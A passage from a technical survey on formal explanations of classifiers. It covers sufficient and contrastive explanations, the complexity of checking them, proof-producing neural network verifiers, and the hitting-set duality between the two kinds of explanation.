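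Counting is different because knowing the worst case isn't enough. In the example, 9 of the 16 inputs are in class 1, one for each group of losses that adds up to at most 4. Counting such groups is the knapsack counting problem, which is #P-complete when the weights are large. A polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy for a perceptron, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for multilayer perceptrons.

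The method fails for networks with a hidden layer because the worst value of one feature can depend on the value of another. The network y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 0.5 outputs class 1 when its two binary inputs differ. Since y is lowest when x₁ equals x₂, no single value of x₁ is worst in every case. With many features and neurons, the checker has to consider combinations of feature values.

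Decision diagrams are easy to check for another reason. The checker deletes the branches that contradict the fixed values. Since no route tests a feature twice, every remaining route belongs to a real completion, and S is sufficient if all of them end in the same class. Finding a minimum sufficient reason, however, is NP-complete even for a single decision tree. This problem is harder for decision trees than for perceptrons, even though decision trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

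### Nearest neighbours, ensembles and additive models

Work from 2025 and early 2026 has found the same boundary between easy and hard checking in three other families of models:

| Model | Checking sufficiency is polynomial | Checking sufficiency is coNP-complete |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Euclidean distance with a fixed number of neighbours; one neighbour with city-block or Hamming distance | three or more neighbours with city-block or Hamming distance |
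| Ensembles of trees | fixed number of trees | unlimited number of trees |
| Ensembles of linear models | one model | two or more models |
| Additive models | few values per feature, or smooth spline components | neural or boosted-tree components with continuous or large discrete ranges |

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority class among the closest ones. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that the difficulty of checking a sufficient reason depends on how the classifier measures distance. With Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two examples form a flat boundary. Each class therefore occupies a polynomial number of regions with flat sides, and a linear program can test whether any completion falls in a given region of the other class. With a single neighbour and city-block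 distance (the sum of the differences in each feature), the checker can copy the values of each example of the other class in turn into the free features. If none of these completions changes class, no completion does, because copying an example's values brings an input closer to that example by at least as much as to any other.

With three neighbours, city-block distance can encode the problem of splitting a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Let v be the list, and store four examples: one at 0 and one at 2v, both in class 1, and two at v, both in class 0. An input is in class 1 only if it is at least as close to 0 and to 2v as it is to v. It is enough to consider inputs whose i-th feature is 0 or 2vᵢ. Choosing 0 brings the input closer to the first example and further from the second by the same amount, vᵢ, and choosing 2vᵢ does the reverse. Both conditions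 hold only when the numbers in the two groups balance. The input 0 is in class 0, so the empty set is sufficient there exactly when no equal split exists. (The paper adds a few extra features to avoid storing the same example twice.)

An ensemble combines the votes of several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares ensembles with the models they contain. For an ensemble of trees, the checker can try every combination of one leaf per tree, discard those whose leaves contradict each other or the fixed features, and add up the votes in each remaining combination. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰. An ensemble with a few deep trees is therefore easier to check than one with many shallow trees.

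Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete even with only two linear models. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. One linear model can test whether a sum is at least the target, and another whether it is at most the target. If class 1 requires both votes, an input is in class 1 only when its sum equals the target. Proving that every completion stays in class 0 then means proving that no selection of the numbers adds up to the target.

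An additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results, so the checker can again set each free feature to its worst value. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this method works as long as the checker can find that value quickly. If a feature has only a few values, the checker tries them all. If its function is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, the checker can find the lowest point with calculus. But if the function is a neural network and the feature has a continuous range, finding the lowest point can be hard even though the network has only one input. Dividing the range into a few bins before training makes the check easy.

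### Minimality reverses the roles

Someone who offers a minimal sufficient reason claims that the set is sufficient and that no feature can be dropped from it. The second claim has a short proof. For each feature in the set, the claimant supplies one input that keeps the instance's values on the rest of the set but gets a different class. For {1,2} in the small network, the inputs (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) do this. For a set of 20 features, the proof consists of 20 such inputs, and the checker runs the classifier on each.

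For a contrastive explanation, minimality is the harder part to prove. One witness proves that Y is contrastive, but to prove that Y is minimal, the claimant must show for each feature in Y that changing only the other features in Y never alters the class. Each of these is a claim that the unchanged features are sufficient. For {1,3} at (1,1,1), the claimant must show that changing feature 3 alone never alters the class, that is, that {1,2} is a sufficient reason. The claimant must also show that changing feature 1 alone never alters the class, that is, that {2,3} is a sufficient reason.

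In practice, these universal claims often cover few cases, because only the features left in Y are free to vary. If Y has two binary features, two runs of the classifier are enough to check minimality, and if it has 20, it takes about a million. By contrast, the fewer features a sufficient reason contains, the more completions the checker must rule out. In a classifier with 60 binary features, a sufficient reason with 20 features has 2⁴⁰ completions, or about a trillion. With real-valued features, proving that even a two-feature contrastive set is minimal means covering infinitely many values.

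Fully checking either kind of minimal set thus means answering one question in NP and one in coNP, and both answers must be yes. Problems of this form make up the class Dᵖ. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) proved that checking a minimal sufficient reason is Dᵖ-complete for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. The proof translates another problem into this one: recognising a prime implicant, which is a list of requirements that guarantees a formula is true but no longer does so if any item is removed. Since a ReLU network can compute any formula, the same argument applies to ReLU networks.

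Proving that a set is minimum requires ruling out every smaller set, including those that share no features with it. For a contrastive explanation with m features, this means proving that no input differing from the instance in fewer than m features has another class, which is a robustness claim in coNP. For a sufficient reason with m features, it means finding a counterexample for every set of m − 1 features. With 60 features and m = 5, there are 487,635 such sets. A single counterexample refutes every set on which it agrees with the instance, but a short list of counterexamples is not guaranteed to refute them all.

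## How verifiers prove sufficiency, and how large the proofs are

A verifier may be able to prove the sufficiency claim an engineer cares about, even if some true claims of sufficiency have no short proof. To test whether S is a sufficient reason at v, the engineer fixes the features in S at their values from v, lets the rest vary within their allowed ranges, and has the verifier search for an input that gets a different class. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, S is sufficient. With many classes, the query involves several comparisons; for a handwritten-digit classifier, the verifier has to show that none of the nine other digits can outscore the original.

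Many verifiers treat features as real numbers. For the small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 0.5, they let each feature take any value from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range also covers the 0/1 inputs, but a counterexample may not be valid because it could set a yes/no feature to 0.4.

### Bounding

The fastest way to prove that no counterexample exists is to compute the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, one layer at a time. The one-line proof that {3} is sufficient at (1,1,1) works this way. With x₃ = 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which rules out class 0. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, however many completions there are.

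Bounds of this kind are always safe, but they are often too wide to prove anything. Consider the function

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − x

for x between −1 and 1. It is never negative, but the bounds don't show this. The two ReLU terms are each at least 0 and the last term is at least −1, so the calculation only shows that g(x) ≥ −1. To reach −1, x would have to be 1 in the last term and 0 in the first. The method allows this because it bounds each term separately and loses track of the fact that x is the same number in all three.

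### Case splitting

One split on the sign of x proves the claim. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0, so g(x) = x + 0 − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so g(x) = −2x, which is at least 0. Within each case the function is linear, so the terms can cancel.

In a larger network, the verifier picks a ReLU neuron whose input could have either sign and considers the active and inactive cases separately. If the bounds in one case still don't settle the question, it splits that case on another neuron. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, so much of a verifier's work goes into computing tighter bounds, which determine the sign of more neurons' inputs before any splitting.

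A verifier can improve on this by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, a method called linear relaxation. Since ReLU(x) ≥ x and ReLU(−x) ≥ 0, adding the two gives g(x) ≥ 0 without splitting on the sign of x. For x between −1 and 1, the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) gives the upper bound ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. These bounds can still be loose. The expression ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x equals 0 for every x, but the lines allow ReLU(x) to be 0.5 at x = 0, so they only show that the expression is at least −0.5. As before, splitting on the sign of x gives the exact answer.

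Verifiers therefore alternate between the two methods, in a procedure called branch and bound. They also search for counterexamples. Because the number of cases can grow very quickly, they usually have a time limit, so a verifier can return "proved", a counterexample or "unknown".

### The proof tree

An answer of "proved" is only as reliable as the verifier, a complicated program that does a lot of rounding. In 2022, Isac and colleagues modified the verifier Marabou to record a proof while it searches. The proof is a tree. Each branching point is a case split, and each leaf is a case in which the remaining constraints, all linear, contradict one another.

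Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, that computes y = ReLU(−2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)). The query asks for an input whose output is between 0.25 and 0.5. None exists, because x₁ − x₂ is at least 1, so the outer ReLU always receives a negative number and outputs 0. The proof tree has three leaves:

- The inner neuron is inactive. This requires x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1.
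- The inner neuron is active and the outer one is inactive. The output is then 0, but the query requires at least 0.25.
- Both neurons are active. The contradiction here takes a short calculation.

Write b₁ and f₁ for the inner neuron's input and output, and b₂ for the outer neuron's input. The third case includes the equations

x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0,
−2f₁ − b₂ = 0,
b₁ − f₁ = 0.

Multiplying the equations by −2, 1 and −2 and adding them gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. But x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1, and b₂ is at least 0 because the outer neuron is active. The left side is therefore at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it can't equal 0. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector, after Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that one exists whenever linear constraints of this kind contradict one another. It has one entry per equation, so the proof for a single leaf is short.

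The checker is much simpler than the verifier. It confirms that the root of the tree matches the original query, then goes through the branches. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a neuron in the network. At each leaf, it multiplies the equations by the recorded weights, adds them up and confirms that the result is a contradiction. The tree may also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds that the verifier derived. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. The checker accepts a lemma only if it follows from a fixed list of rules. None of this requires division, which makes rounding errors less of a problem.

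The size of the whole proof depends on the number of leaves, which can double with every undecided neuron. Farkas vectors keep each leaf short but do not limit the number of leaves.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so a tree could in principle have 2³⁰⁰ leaves. Marabou reported no violation for 113 of 180 queries, and the proofs for these had about 1.46 million leaves, an average of roughly 13,000 each. Recording the proofs added an average of 5.7% to the running time.

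The check failed on 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. One bad leaf invalidates a proof, and the failures affected 16 of the 113 proofs. cvc5, a slower solver that uses exact arithmetic, then showed that all 77 cases were contradictory, in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers were right, but some of its recorded weights were wrong. Marabou also simplified each query before it started recording the proof, so the check would not have caught an error in that step.

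### Making the proofs smaller

The proof-producing version of Marabou records far more lemmas than are needed to derive the final contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage method for removing the unnecessary ones.

The first stage works backwards from each leaf. The contradiction at a leaf uses one bound for each variable in the combined equation, the upper bound if the variable's coefficient is positive and the lower bound if it is negative. The algorithm keeps the lemmas that supplied those bounds, along with every lemma they relied on directly or indirectly, and deletes the rest.

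The second stage uses slack, the amount by which the combined total falls further below zero than a contradiction needs. In the paper's example, the total is at most −2, and one of the bounds behind it comes from a lemma that lowered a variable's maximum from 1 to 0. Without the lemma the total is at most −1, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be removed. The algorithm tries the lemmas that matter least first and stops when it has used up the slack, which is often large. This removes as many as possible from a single leaf or lemma, though not necessarily from the whole tree. A second version starts with the lemmas that rely on the most others, since removing one of these may make many more unnecessary.

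The table shows the second version's results on six sets of queries. Proof size is the average number of recorded vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Queries | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
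| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Minimisation shrank proofs by 37 to 82% and cut checking time by about 30 to 88%. Verification took 7 to 20% longer on five of the six sets and slightly less time on the wine classifier. The CORA result matters most for anyone who wants to rely on a separate checker. Before minimisation, checking a proof took longer than finding it (1,633 seconds against 1,278). Afterwards, checking took about a quarter as long as verification.

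Smaller proofs also let the verifier finish more often. With 16 GB of memory, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82. The version with only the first stage of minimisation never ran out and proved 107, although 29 queries now reached the five-hour limit. Savings of this size help with particular networks, but the number of leaves still doubles with each further split.

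Proofs could also help limit the number of leaves. In the example with three leaves, the first contradiction depends only on the inner neuron being inactive. If the network had ten other undecided neurons, a verifier could record that the inner neuron must be active and skip all 1,024 combinations of the others' states with that neuron inactive. Such a fact is called a conflict clause, and much of the speed of solvers for logical formulas comes from learning these clauses during the search. A recorded proof can supply them because its weights show which constraints a contradiction used. Isac and colleagues suggest using their dependency analysis to find clauses that rule out large parts of the search.

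### Proofs from a simplified network

Linear relaxation can prove a claim without splitting. It replaces the network with a simpler function that allows every output the network could produce, and perhaps some others. If none of these outputs changes the class, none of the network's outputs does either. Computer scientists call this abstraction. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses it to free many features at once.

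Testing features one at a time doesn't show that they can all be free together. In the small network at (1,1,1), changing only feature 1 or only feature 3 doesn't alter the class, but changing both gives (0,1,0), which is in class 0.

FAME avoids this mistake with a calculation much like the one for perceptrons. For each other class, linear relaxation gives a weighted sum of the features that is at least as large as that class's lead over the original class. Suppose this sum is −4 at the instance, and three features can each raise it by at most 1. The sum then stays at or below −1 whatever values those features take, so the class can't overtake the original. If the same is true for every other class, all three features can be freed together, and the remaining fixed features form a sufficient reason.

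With two classes, freeing the features with the smallest effects first gives the largest set that the bounds allow. With more classes, a feature may have a small effect on one comparison between classes and a large effect on another, and finding the largest set is NP-hard. FAME approximates this set by freeing the feature with the smallest worst-case effect at each step. In a single round, it freed on average at most nine fewer features than an exact solver and was 9 to 12 times as fast.

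The bounds get looser as more features vary. FAME therefore starts with a smaller region in which only a limited number of features may change at once. It frees at most that many features, then recomputes the bounds. For a convolutional digit classifier, repeating these steps reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122.

A checker for such a proof would have to check the final sum and confirm that the straight lines enclose each neuron's behaviour. Isac and colleagues give this second requirement as the reason their proof trees don't yet cover abstraction.

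### How far verified sufficient reasons scale

Nearly all recent progress concerns sufficient reasons that hold within a radius of the input. For neural network explanations that cover every allowed input, Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement since the first experiments in 2019 (*Trustable Explainable AI*, 2026). The experiments on counterfactuals by Ignatiev and colleagues, which also set no radius, used networks with only 24 hidden neurons and allowed up to five minutes per explanation.

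Verifiers can handle much larger networks when sufficiency only has to hold within a radius. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a tool that sends a verifier a long series of similar queries. It reuses earlier case splits and starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest in the previous search. On the smaller networks, this made it up to 16 times as fast as an earlier strategy using the same verifier. The table gives its average results on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1.

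| Network | ReLU neurons | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 neurons | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 neurons | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Three-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Seven-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The last row is an average over only three images. Both convolutional networks were trained to make their robustness easier to verify, so the times may not apply to ordinary networks of the same size. A person also can't learn much from an explanation that includes 457 of 784 pixels.

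On the large networks, verifiers can prove that an explanation is sufficient without showing that it is minimal. The usual method keeps a pixel in the explanation whenever the verifier fails to prove that it can be left free, even if the verifier simply ran out of time. Fixing these extra pixels can't make the explanation insufficient. But on the seven-layer network, with a limit of 60 seconds per query, this method ran for about four hours per image and returned 452 pixels without finding any counterexamples. The explanation was sufficient within the radius, but there was no evidence that any of its pixels was necessary.

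De Palma and Urban respond by putting the undecided pixels in a separate group and letting them vary in later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find. Of the 457 pixels in the last row, 207 have a counterexample and 249 remain undecided, on average. However, these counterexamples may also change undecided pixels. A counterexample proves that a pixel is needed in a minimal sufficient reason only if it leaves all the other pixels in the explanation unchanged. The counterexamples for the 207 pixels therefore identify changes that matter, but they don't prove that the explanation is minimal. If the verifier never runs out of time, there are no undecided pixels and the two definitions agree.

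FAME's tests used smaller changes, of at most 0.05 per pixel for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, and ran on a single Apple M2 Pro computer. The table compares FAME with VERIX+, an earlier tool that uses Marabou for exact answers. Each cell gives the average number of features in the explanation and the time to compute it.

| Classifier | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
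| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

Run alone, FAME was faster on all four networks and gave smaller explanations on three. Its explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network were about 19 features larger, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. FAME's sets are minimal only relative to its approximate bounds, so the final run of VERIX+ can remove more features, as it did for the convolutional digit classifier. The methods in the first and last columns both aim for minimal sets, but their results differ by 56 pixels on the first network. This can happen because minimal sets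 can vary a lot in size and neither tool searches for the smallest one.

A verifier's explanation is not yet a proof that someone else can check, so a reader has to trust the verifier or run another one. De Palma and Urban measure the time it takes to find an explanation. The largest network in the proof-minimisation experiments had 1,750 ReLU neurons, less than a hundredth of the number in FaVeX's largest network.

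### When the explainer has a bug

That trust can be misplaced even for simpler models. The software library PyXAI explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say that the library's explanations are faithful because it computes them from the model itself. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Huang, Izza and colleagues tested this claim and found incorrect explanations on most of the datasets.

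The method checks the sets of features that the library returns against the formal definitions. For an abductive explanation, it checks whether the set is sufficient and, if so, whether it is minimal. For a contrastive explanation, it checks whether changing the features in the set can alter the class and, if so, whether the set is minimal. It reports the two kinds of failure separately, which turned out to be important in the dispute that followed.

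In *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, a reply on the project's website, PyXAI's developers accept one error. A random forest with two classes takes a vote among its trees, which can tie if the number of trees is even. PyXAI did not apply its tie-breaking rule properly, so some of its explanations were wrong. The developers fixed the bug, and add that such cases look infrequent in the critics' figures and would probably be rarer in forests with more trees.

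The reply attributes most of the other discrepancies to a difference in definitions. The critics' explanations are sets of features with fixed values, while PyXAI's consist of conditions that appear in the trees. Its example is a forest with a numerical feature A and a yes/no feature B. An input is in the positive class if A is above 5 and at most 30, or if A is above 5 and B is false. At the instance with A = 25 and B false, fixing A is enough, so {A} is the only minimal sufficient reason under the critics' definition. PyXAI returns two explanations, "A is above 5 and at most 30" and "A is above 5 and B is false". The critics would count the second as not minimal because it includes B, but it also covers inputs where A is 40 and B is false, which the first does not.

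This defence works for minimality but not for sufficiency. If a list of conditions guarantees the class for every input that meets them, then fixing the features involved at the instance's values must guarantee it too, since those values meet the conditions. An explanation that fails the sufficiency check is therefore wrong under both definitions. According to the reply, the main cause of these failures is the tie-breaking bug.

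The developers also object that the critics tested contrastive explanations without PyXAI's domain theory, the rules that describe how conditions relate. Without these rules, a solver may treat "A is above 30" as true and "A is above 5" as false, and so find a change of class that no real input could produce. When the domain theory was switched on, PyXAI no longer returned the incorrect contrastive explanations in the critics' two examples. A user could have caught the errors by asking for a witness, because no real input would have passed the check.

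The tie-breaking bug is harder to catch with a proof. If the solver's description of the forest contains the wrong tie rule, the solver can produce a valid proof about a slightly different classifier. Running the real forest on a completion with a tied vote would expose the error, but someone has to find such a completion first.

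## The hitting-set duality: proof, conditions and extension to circuits

A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. The minimal sufficient reasons for an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal contrastive explanations, so a complete list of those explanations determines all the minimal sufficient reasons with no further runs of the classifier. The minimal contrastive explanations are likewise exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons.

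### The proof

The proof needs only the complement relation and monotonicity. A set S is sufficient exactly when the features outside S are not contrastive. By monotonicity, the features outside S are contrastive exactly when they contain a whole minimal contrastive explanation Y. And Y lies wholly outside S exactly when S and Y have no feature in common. Hence:

S is a sufficient reason exactly when it shares a feature with every minimal contrastive explanation.

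The sufficient reasons are therefore the same sets as the hitting sets, so the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets. For the other direction, Y is contrastive exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. That means the features outside Y contain no minimal sufficient reason, so every minimal sufficient reason includes a feature from Y.

In the small network at (1,1,1), the minimal contrastive explanations are {1,3} and {2,3}. Feature 3 hits both sets by itself. A hitting set without feature 3 needs feature 1 to hit {1,3} and feature 2 to hit {2,3}. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {3} and {1,2}, which are the minimal sufficient reasons found earlier. Conversely, a set that hits both {3} and {1,2} must contain feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so the minimal hitting sets are the contrastive explanations {1,3} and {2,3}.

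The list of contrastive explanations must be complete. Someone who had found only {1,3} would wrongly conclude that {1} is a sufficient reason, even though (1,0,0) is in class 0. An incomplete list still gives a lower bound on the size of sufficient reasons. Every sufficient reason must hit every contrastive explanation on the list, so it has at least as many features as the list's smallest hitting set.

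This is also why the duality doesn't provide short proofs of sufficiency, which the complexity results make unlikely. Given a list of contrastive explanations, each with its witness, a checker could quickly confirm that every entry is valid and that S hits them all. But the checker would also have to confirm that the list is complete, which depends on all inputs and is as hard to check as the sufficiency of S.

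Either list can also be far longer than the other. For example, suppose a classifier takes 20 binary features, grouped into ten pairs, and outputs class 1 if every pair contains at least one 1. When all the features are 1, each pair is a minimal contrastive explanation, so there are ten. A minimal sufficient reason picks one feature from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the classifier instead outputs class 1 when at least one pair has both features equal to 1, there are ten minimal sufficient reasons and 1,024 minimal contrastive explanations.

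In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues computed both lists in full for boosted trees trained on six tabular datasets, and the lists were much closer in length. Depending on the dataset, an instance had on average between 1.8 and 59.2 minimal sufficient reasons and between 2.0 and 66.8 minimal contrastive explanations. The contrastive explanations were smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for the sufficient reasons.

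### Which features appear in explanations

A feature occurs in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some minimal contrastive explanation. If a feature i is in a minimal sufficient reason S, then removing i from S leaves some minimal contrastive explanation Y unhit, because S is a minimal hitting set. S itself hits Y, so i is the only feature they share. The same argument with the two kinds of explanation swapped proves the converse.

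So the same features are relevant to a decision under either kind of explanation. This notion of relevance is narrower than it sounds. As noted earlier, feature 1 appears in no minimal explanation of the input (1,0,0), so it is irrelevant there. Yet changing feature 2 alone alters the class only because feature 1 equals 1. A contrastive explanation depends on the values of all the unchanged features but does not list them.

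A feature occurs in every minimal sufficient reason exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation by itself. If changing feature i alone can alter the class, {i} is a minimal contrastive explanation, so every sufficient reason has to hit it. If changing i alone can't alter the class, the other features together are sufficient, so they contain a minimal sufficient reason without i. By the same reasoning, a feature occurs in every minimal contrastive explanation exactly when it is sufficient by itself, as feature 3 is at (1,1,1).

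These two questions differ a lot in computational difficulty. To find out whether a binary feature is in every minimal sufficient reason, it is enough to flip it and run the classifier once. To show that a feature is in at least one, it is enough to find a sufficient set that stops being sufficient when the feature is dropped. One input is enough to show that the smaller set is not sufficient, but the sufficiency of the original set is a claim about all completions, so the question belongs to Σ₂ᵖ and has no obvious short certificate.

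Ignatiev and colleagues used single-feature explanations to examine a classifier that separates real handwritten digits from fakes made by an image generator, with 80% accuracy on test images. For a real image of a 6, changing any one of many pixels could flip the classification. Several of these pixels lay at the edge of the image, outside the digit. The generator tends to leave a few grey pixels there, which real images seldom have, so the classifier had learned to use this defect to identify fakes. By the duality, every sufficient reason for classifying this image as real must include every pixel that could flip the classification on its own.

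They also compared contrastive explanations with SHAP's feature scores. On 100 random images, the 100 smallest contrastive explanations they found covered about 60 of the 784 pixels on average. An equal number of SHAP's top-scoring pixels included 40% of these, compared with about 8% expected by chance. SHAP therefore picks up some of the relevant pixels, but more than half of its top-scoring pixels were not in these explanations.

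### From faulty machines to classifiers

Raymond Reiter proved the theorem in 1987, before explainable AI, for the problem of finding the broken parts in a machine. Suppose two lamps share a fuse, and both are switched on but dark. If the fuse and bulb A both worked, lamp A would be lit, so at least one of them is broken. Reiter called a set of parts that cannot all be working a conflict. The fuse and bulb A form one conflict, and the fuse and bulb B form another. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would account for everything observed. The diagnoses here are the fuse alone and both bulbs together. They are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and the conflicts and diagnoses have the same pattern as the sets in the small network.

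Logicians later used the same relation for any inconsistent collection of statements, in which some statements are fixed as background and the rest can be removed. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of removable statements that contradicts the background, but would no longer do so if any one of them were dropped. A minimal correction subset is a set of statements whose removal restores consistency, but only if all of them are removed. The minimal correction subsets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsatisfiable subsets, and vice versa.

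Ignatiev and colleagues connected this to classifiers by writing a prediction as a contradiction. For the small network at (1,1,1), the background is "the network outputs class 0", and the removable statements are x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1. Together, these statements contradict the background, since the network outputs class 1 on this input. The statement x₃ = 1 alone contradicts the background, so it is a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and {3} is a minimal sufficient reason. Removing x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1 allows the input (0,1,0), which is in class 0, so {1,3} is a minimal correction subset and a minimal contrastive explanation. Their proof of the duality consists of this translation and a citation of Reiter. The translation is useful in practice because algorithms developed over decades for contradictory formulas also work for explanations, with minor changes.

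### Explanations that hold for every input

A year before the 2020 theorem, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a similar result in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. The two are easy to confuse, but the earlier result concerns a class as a whole rather than a particular instance. An explanation of a class is a minimal list of feature values that guarantees an input is in the class, and a counterexample is a minimal list that guarantees it is not. For class 1 in the small network, the explanations are "x₃ = 1" and "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1", and the counterexamples are "x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0" and "x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0".

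The theorem is that every explanation disagrees with every counterexample about the value of at least one feature. If they agreed on every feature they share, a single input could match both, and it would have to be both in the class and outside it. Here, one set hits another when the two give conflicting values to a feature, rather than when they have a feature in common.

In this result, a counterexample, like a sufficient reason, is a claim about every input that matches it. It is in fact a sufficient reason for the label "not class 1", so it is just as hard to check. Contrastive explanations are attractive as evidence because they are easier to check than sufficient reasons, and counterexamples in this sense lack that advantage.

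The two theorems are still connected. The features on which a counterexample conflicts with a given instance form a contrastive set, and every minimal contrastive explanation arises in this way. For example, the instance (1,0,0) is in class 0, and the counterexamples to class 0 are "x₃ = 1" and "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1". The first conflicts with the instance on feature 3 and the second on feature 2, which gives the contrastive explanations {3} and {2}.

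"Global" has another meaning in work that looks for a single set of features for all inputs. Bassan and colleagues call S a global sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason at every input, and Y a global contrastive reason if changing only Y can alter the class at every input. The two are not dual. In the small network, the only global sufficient reason is {1,2,3}, because each feature affects the class at some input. The minimal global contrastive reasons are {1,3} and {2,3}, whose minimal hitting sets are {3} and {1,2}, not {1,2,3}.

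The complement relation fails because, if S is not sufficient at every input, the features outside S are contrastive for at least one input but not necessarily for all of them. Replacing "at every input" with "at some input" in the contrastive definition restores the duality. It also explains why there is always exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, a result that Bassan and colleagues cite from earlier work. Any change to the input that alters the class can be made one feature at a time, and the class must change at one of the steps, so every minimal set that is contrastive at some input has a single feature. The only minimal hitting set of a collection of single-feature sets is their union.

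### The same theorem within a radius

The proof works for any fixed collection of inputs that includes the instance, as long as both kinds of explanation refer to the same collection, because it never uses the fact that the free features can take all their values. Huang and Marques-Silva prove the case where the collection is every input within distance ε of the instance.

Their earlier example assigns class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. At (1,1,1), if the changes can sum to at most 1, the only minimal sufficient reason is {1}. By the duality, {1} is also the only minimal contrastive explanation. If the changes can sum to more than 2, raising x₂ or x₃ alone past 3 also changes the class. The minimal contrastive explanations are then {1}, {2} and {3}, so the only sufficient reason is {1,2,3}.

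The theorem fails when the sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are computed at different radii. The sufficient reason {1} at radius 1 shares no feature with the contrastive explanation {2} at radius 2.5. An engineer who combines a verifier's proof at one radius with counterexamples from a search at a larger one therefore can't conclude anything from whether their features overlap.

The duality also shows that the number of minimal sufficient reasons can fall as the radius grows, contrary to what Huang and Marques-Silva state. In their own two-feature example, both features must change at radius 0.5, but changing either is enough at radius 1. At radius 0.5, the only minimal contrastive explanation is {1,2}, so by duality there are two minimal sufficient reasons, {1} and {2}. At radius 1, the minimal contrastive explanations are {1} and {2}, so the only minimal sufficient reason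 is {1,2}.

### Contrastive explanations for one target class

Ignatiev and colleagues call a contrastive explanation targeted if it must lead to one particular class, and point out that the duality does not cover targeted explanations.

Suppose a lender looks at two yes/no features, high income (feature 1) and good credit history (feature 2). An applicant with low income and a good history gets a small loan. Changing only the income to high would get them a large loan, changing only the history to bad would get them no loan, and changing both would still get them a small loan. Both {1} and {2} are therefore contrastive explanations, so the only sufficient reason for the small loan is {1,2}. If we target the large loan, the only contrastive explanation is {1}, so the minimal hitting set is also {1}. But {1} isn't a sufficient reason for the small loan, because an applicant with low income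 may still be refused.

The set {1} does guarantee that the applicant won't get a large loan. In general, the minimal hitting sets of the targeted explanations are the minimal sets of features that rule out the target. This is because Darwiche's remedy of merging all the classes except the target leaves an ordinary two-class classifier, to which the theorem applies.

### Probabilistic explanations

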